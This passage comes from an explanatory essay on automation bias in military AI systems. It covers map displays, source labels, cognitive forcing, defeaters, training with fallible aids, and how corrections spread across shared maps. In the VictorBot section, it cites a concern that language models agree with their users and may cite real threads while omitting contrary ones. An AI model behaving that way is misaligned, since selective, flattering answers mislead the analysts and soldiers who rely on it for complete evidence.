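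The death of Elaine Herzberg partly fits this description. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed her in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers had contributed to the crash. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

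Blame follows a less regular pattern in military cases. Sometimes the last person to act receives it, but sometimes nobody receives much. After the F-15s shot down the two Black Hawks, the only person to face a court-martial was a controller aboard the radar aircraft, who was acquitted. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, without criminal charges.

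Suppliers have strong legal protection in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, ruling that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force in wartime. In 1988, the Supreme Court had also limited claims over design faults in military equipment. A contractor is generally protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A sergeant is always subject to military discipline. This difference supports Elish's concern, even though armies often punish nobody.

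According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the June 2026 memorandum places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That is reasonable for choices commanders control, such as where to use a system and how much time to allow for checks, but less so for a software flaw that a commander could not have found. International law can still require the state to pay compensation for unlawful acts by its forces, whoever in the chain was at fault.

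### Whether accountability keeps people attentive

A common reply to Elish is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. An experiment by Skitka and others, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, supports this only for people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Participants who knew beforehand that they would be accountable in this way followed fewer wrong cues and missed fewer events that the system did not announce. Those accountable only for the separate task of tracking a target made more errors, as did those not accountable for anything.

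The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. If a unit judges its analysts by how many targets they process in an hour, they may check less. If only those who overrule the system have to explain themselves, people will protect themselves by agreeing with it, as the Canadian judges and lawyers did. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe American doctors who risk being labelled overprescribers, and even losing their licences, if they depart from a prescription-monitoring system's advice. An army that wants accountability to improve accuracy would have to question those who wrongly accept the system's advice as closely as those who wrongly reject it.

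Accountability also can't make people check information they can't get. A sergeant who will have to explain any deaths has a good reason to look at the windows, but can't find out how old a report is if the device hides it. Blaming the sergeant for not knowing would not make the next patrol safer. The threat of blame could instead make the designers and the officers who accepted the device more careful, because they could have put the time on the screen.

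## Displays, training and procedures for handling a disagreement

A warning can reduce the number of wrong reports soldiers follow simply by making them follow fewer reports overall. Suppose a system gives 90 correct reports and 10 wrong ones, and soldiers reject 10 of the correct ones and follow 6 of the wrong ones. After the designers add a general warning, the soldiers reject 30 correct reports and follow 4 wrong ones, so the warning has prevented 2 errors and caused 20. A useful remedy has to help soldiers tell correct reports from wrong ones, and experiments on displays and prompts suggest that this is much harder than raising or lowering their trust in the system.

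### Age, source and gaps on the map

The sergeant's map could have shown when the drone last observed the farmhouse. The time matters because, in the earlier calculation, a sighting and a "clear" together give a 25% chance of an enemy if the "clear" is recent, but 62.5% if fighters have had time to move in since. A short label, "No hostile track, drone 06:10, upper floor not seen", would show the sergeant the report's age, its source and the main thing the drone did not see.

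American and NATO standards for map symbols already reserve space for some of this. Users can put the time of the information beside a symbol, along with a letter from A to F that grades the source and a number from 1 to 6 that grades the content. A dashed outline marks an identity that is only assumed.

Adding three items to each of forty symbols would clutter a phone-sized screen with 120 more items. Designers can hide these items until the user taps a symbol, but a soldier under fire is unlikely to tap. They can also make symbols fade with age, which takes no effort to read, but they then have to choose how fast each kind of symbol fades, since a truck's should fade within seconds and a bridge's over months.

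Where the map has no symbol, there is nothing to label with a time, so the software has to shade the ground itself to distinguish "not observed" from "clear". Many strategy games do this by greying out whatever the player's units can't currently see. To shade the map this way, the software needs a record of where each camera pointed and what blocked its view. Nearly the whole map would be grey on most days, and soldiers might stop noticing the shading.

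Some evidence supports displaying the AI's confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares several interface aids and reports that showing this confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Asking people to rate their own confidence made little difference, and users still tended to follow some wrong advice. A confidence figure helps only if it matches how often the system is right, and a classifier's raw score may not match.

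### Showing each source's verdict

Designers could also show what each sensor found before the software merged the results. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this idea with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system assessed each car's photographs, its technical specifications and both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. Half of each group also received written explanations.

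The separate verdicts made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The share who followed it when it was right rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, and the share who overruled it when it was wrong fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The change came from cases where the photographs and the specifications agreed, because people treated agreement as confirmation. Seeing the two disagree did not change people's decisions.

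The way the researchers chose the cars limits what the experiment shows about military maps. They picked cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the AI more likely to be right, but the participants didn't know that. When a camera and a radar independently agree about a truck, a soldier usually has good reason to be more confident. The experiment is more like a case where a decoy fools both sensors, or where one villager's tip arrives by two routes.

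Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, again because people followed the AI more. There was no sign that they became better at spotting its errors. Even the group with both aids was right only 66.9% of the time, while accepting every verdict would have given 75%. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of arguing for each verdict.

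An explanation is more useful if it makes checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced mistaken reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A button that opens the footage at the right second would probably help an analyst more than a sentence about why the farmhouse is clear.

### VictorBot's links to its sources

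The US Army is building a chatbot, VictorBot, as part of Victor, a platform with a forum where soldiers post questions and experience from the field. VictorBot searches the posts, writes an answer and cites the threads it used, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, which draws on WIRED's interview with the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller. Miller said the data came from more than 500 repositories and included material from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. He gave the example of a soldier who needs to configure electromagnetic warfare equipment for a mission and would otherwise have to find a specialist or search through separate manuals.

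The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes Victor as a source of doctrine and lessons learned, so it would not help the sergeant identify who is in the farmhouse. A first group of soldiers and civilians began testing it in August, and the Army planned a wider release in the autumn. The same kind of link to a source could still help with a written intelligence summary. If the report on the Chinese ship had linked each claim to a line of the manifest, a reader could have checked the cargo in a minute.

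A citation makes an invented claim easier to catch, but only if the reader opens the thread and sees that the claim isn't there. The soldier who wrote the post may also have been wrong, and three cited threads may all repeat one unit's experience. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. That result is encouraging, but VictorBot's developers have published no comparable test.

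Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told WIRED that language models tend to agree with their users, which he thought could be especially worrying in intelligence analysis. A soldier who asks for evidence that a farm is hostile may get an answer that cites real threads but omits those suggesting otherwise. The links would all work, and nothing on the screen would show that threads had been left out.

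### Judgement before advice

A device could hide the farmhouse's status until the sergeant has entered what is visible. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt automatic acceptance of a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to aviation checklists and to medicine, where doctors may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Hiding the status would keep the word "clear" from influencing the sergeant's entry, which matters because the formulas for combining two sources assume that their errors are independent.

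Studies of these prompts have produced mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, asking for a judgement first or withholding the advice reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, mentions studies in which forcing made automation bias worse, and links this to doctors tiring of alerts. Stricter prompts can improve decisions but make a tool less pleasant to use, and soldiers may switch off a tool they dislike.

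Few of these findings include how often people rejected correct advice. One experiment that considered both this error and wrongly relying on advice had 400 participants solve logic problems and estimate quantities from pictures. It tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that each reduced wrong reliance in at least some versions, but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some versions, people became more confident after deciding poorly whether to rely on the advice.

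Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

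The gain comes from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. The rule also lets through more of its wrong ones:

| When the person and the AI disagree | People who receive the AI's advice | A second person who has not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% adopt its answer | 71% give the same answer |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% reject its answer | 47% give the opposite answer |

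In 100 cases, the independent second person therefore accepts about 7.8 more correct AI answers and 4.3 more wrong ones. The rule is worth using if both errors are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, giving people the advice and letting them decide works better on these figures.

In the farmhouse example, standing in the open before an enemy is twenty times as bad as taking cover needlessly. The rule would suit a "hostile" alert when the only question is whether to take cover, because rejecting a correct alert is the worse mistake. But when the map shows "clear" and the sergeant sees a man, accepting a wrong "clear" is the worse mistake, so letting a second soldier's vote overrule the sighting would be dangerous.

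The rule also depends on people being good at the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people working alone got right 51% of the time. Two soldiers who can't see behind the barn would add little to a report about the ground there. Across the ten datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, which a patrol of eight could manage for one window but not for every building in a village. Berger and colleagues paired answers that people had already given separately, so they did not test teams working together.

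### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding "epistemic friction", features that make it harder to accept a system's output without thinking. One such tool is the reflection machine, which Pim Haselager and others developed for medical decisions. It prompts the user with questions about why the system might have made a recommendation, what other interpretations are possible and what the system may have overlooked. When the analyst at battalion headquarters marks the farmhouse clear, the question might be how many men got into the truck.

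A reflection machine could be biased or fail to raise the important question. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this is less dangerous than a wrong recommendation, because the tool presents questions instead of factual claims. But a question can also steer people. "Could the soldier have mistaken a coat for a man?" and "Could someone have entered since 06:10?" are both reasonable, and an analyst who sees only one of them may lean towards the answer it implies.

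Defeaters, an idea from Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman, are reasons to doubt a particular output. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the data behind the output, such as "footage 40 minutes old; upper floor not visible". A rebutting defeater is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as "soldier reports armed man, upstairs window, 06:50". Designers could attach both to the recommended route across the yard, so that the application prompts the patrol to reconsider when the footage passes a certain age or anyone reports a person in the house. Balis and O'Neill describe a similar safeguard, software that warns an operator when incoming data starts to differ from what the AI has handled before.

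Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters against automation bias because these show the user the contrary evidence. However, the software must already have that evidence. If the sergeant is the only person who can see the window and has not yet typed anything, the software cannot show a rebutting defeater. It could still show an undercutting defeater, since the age of the footage is on record.

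Both tools take time and attention, so Jovchevski and colleagues recommend them only for tasks without severe time pressure. They suggest placing them at particular points in an operation, such as when staff review a target. They also accept that users may answer the questions mechanically or ignore frequent defeaters. To discourage mechanical answers, they propose varying the follow-up questions and basing them on what the user wrote, though they warn that a person and a language model may settle into a routine over months. Their case for the tools is philosophical, and the paper includes no experiment on whether soldiers who used them would make fewer errors of either kind.

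### Practice with a system that is sometimes wrong

Soldiers can learn to check a system by seeing it make errors during training. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 volunteers run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Volunteers who had seen a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the evidence behind the aid's advice. Those who followed wrong advice tended to have checked least, but the experiment was too small to show how many errors such training would prevent.

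Instructors have to decide how often the training system should be wrong. If the real system makes one error in 100 reports, a training day with 50 reports has about a 60% chance of containing no errors. Instructors can plant ten errors to make sure soldiers see some, but soldiers may then conclude that the real system is wrong 20% of the time. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling soldiers afterwards which errors they planted and how often the real system fails on that kind of question.

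Feedback should cover reports that soldiers wrongly rejected as well as those they wrongly followed. A patrol that goes round an empty farm because it disbelieved a correct report that the farm was clear finishes the exercise safely and may think it did well. If instructors criticise only the patrol that trusted a wrong report and walked into an ambush, everyone learns to distrust the map. Instructors should also tell the soldiers how accurate the system was. The West Point cadets were never told that their adviser was right only half the time.

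Soldiers also need exercises without a working network, so that they can practise noticing when the friendly symbols on a disconnected device have stopped moving. They need to keep up their map reading, radio reporting and vehicle recognition too, because these skills may decline when software does these tasks. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a possible example of such a decline among doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed.

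Jamming in an exercise such as Ivy Mass gives soldiers some of this practice, but it takes up training hours and delays testing everything that depends on the network. Balis and O'Neill want simulations and exercises to involve people beyond the small group already enthusiastic about AI. They cite an AI project at BT, the British telephone company, that worked best when the data experts worked with the longest-serving engineers, whom one might have expected to be suspicious.

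### Correcting the shared map

At 06:50 the sergeant radios the company commander and types in the sighting. US soldiers learn to report an enemy by size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment, so the entry might read "one man, standing, upstairs north window, unit unknown, 06:50, rifle". That format has no field for noting that the map shows the house as clear. Unless the sergeant adds this, a busy analyst may file the sighting without noticing that it contradicts the map.

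The sergeant can usually add an observation but not change another unit's track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008) assigns responsibility for maintaining an older American shared map to commands, services and agencies. According to another Joint Chiefs manual, matching software and rules on reporting responsibility determine which unit reports an object on the radio networks that exchange tracks. A sergeant with binoculars has no sensor on such a network, so someone at a headquarters must act on the sergeant's report. The Army's public accounts don't explain who can overrule an entry in NGC2.

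If new map entries need approval, other units still see a green outline in the meantime, and a neighbouring platoon walking at 4 km/h covers about 670 metres in ten minutes. If every sighting immediately turns a house red, the platoon gets the warning sooner but also gets the mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 farmhouses, automatic correction would produce 36 wrong red marks for every 12 right ones. Fusion rules that assign a conflict to "don't know" would leave the house marked as disputed, if the map has a symbol for that.

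Suppose the analyst agrees with the sergeant at 06:58 and changes the house to hostile. The green outline can return in several ways:

- A vehicle that lost its connection at 06:45 reconnects at 07:10 and sends its old copy. If the software goes by the time a message arrived instead of the time of the observation, the older status replaces the newer one.
- The rule that set the status runs again, finds no hostile track at the house because the analyst changed only the symbol, and marks it clear.
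- Another system keeps a separate copy that the correction never reached, and sends it back.

Database engineers replace a deleted record with a marker called a tombstone, which passes the deletion on to devices that reconnect with old copies. If they remove the marker before every device has reconnected, an old copy can restore the record. For separate systems, MITRE's patent *Track associator* describes giving a track one global identifier and querying the other system for matching tracks, so that a correction can reach both copies. If the query finds no match, the other system's old copy stays as it is.

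Moving a correction between networks can also remove the details that make it useful. *Common Message Sets Across Data Links* (Wood, Garza and colleagues, 2022) states that operators can transfer tracks between existing data links by hand, but a track may lose most of its properties once it leaves its original link. The entry "one soldier's sighting, 06:50, not confirmed" could arrive on the next unit's screen as a plain red symbol.

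Suppose the sergeant gets a better view at 07:05 and finds that the man was a coat on a hook. By then the neighbouring platoon has taken a detour, an analyst has written "armed men at the farm" in a summary, and a gun crew has the house on its list of possible targets. The software can withdraw the red symbol and alert the gun crew if the symbol and the target entry carry the identifier of the original sighting. It can't withdraw the sentence in the summary if the analyst didn't link it to the sighting, and a reader may later enter that sentence as a new report.

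People also keep using information after someone has corrected it. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had volunteers read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many volunteers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The effect was weaker when the correction gave another cause for the fire. A correction such as "the figure was a coat on a hook" should therefore work better than "disregard the 06:50 report", and it takes no longer to send.

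### Judging the whole arrangement

An accurate classifier does not help the neighbouring platoon if the sergeant's correction takes half an hour to reach that platoon's screen. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that armies should judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures suits the operation, as well as whether the AI model is reliable. He uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. He accepts reliability as a test for puzzles, such as identifying an enemy vehicle, but finds it less useful for mysteries, such as what the enemy intends.

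In his commentary, Pfaff proposes that commanders ask whether the arrangement of people and machines detects the relevant information and presents it clearly, whether it produces plausible explanations of that information, and whether those explanations lead to timely decisions that feedback then improves. They should repeat the assessment in every decision cycle, because an arrangement that worked in the desert may not work in a wet valley. He also discusses an argument by John Zerilli and others that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it and lose their own skills.

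Whether a man is upstairs at the farmhouse is a puzzle, so the Army still needs the system's error rates. Pfaff's approach adds questions that those rates don't cover, such as whether the sergeant could see how old the footage was and whether the correction reached the gun crew. An assessor could time and count these things in an exercise. But Pfaff sets no thresholds for good fit, and without them a commander could call almost any arrangement suitable after it had worked once.

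Balis and O'Neill's framework for trust covers the decision to use AI, the data, the process, the output and, separately, the surrounding organisation. They expect armies that neglect the organisation to merely digitise their old procedures. Some of the reformers they describe want flatter, smaller headquarters with civilians in senior positions, while others want to abolish the present staff system. Balis and O'Neill recommend testing different headquarters in wargames and simulations first. They also suggest "continuing trustworthiness" checks, modelled on the inspections that keep aircraft fit to fly, which would matter whenever a supplier replaces a model.

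One of their examples shows how easily an organisation can restore confidence without measuring reliability. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute. This gave the supervisor a strong reason to be careful, but if one parachute in 1,000 were faulty, the supervisor would still land safely on 99.9% of jumps.

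Balis and O'Neill wrote in 2022, before the Army had fielded NGC2, and drew on interviews and earlier literature. Their case for a flatter headquarters is plausible for the sergeant's sighting, which would pass through fewer people before reaching the map. But any of the people bypassed might have asked whether the sergeant had mistaken a coat for a man, so a wargame testing such a headquarters would have to count false corrections as well as minutes saved.
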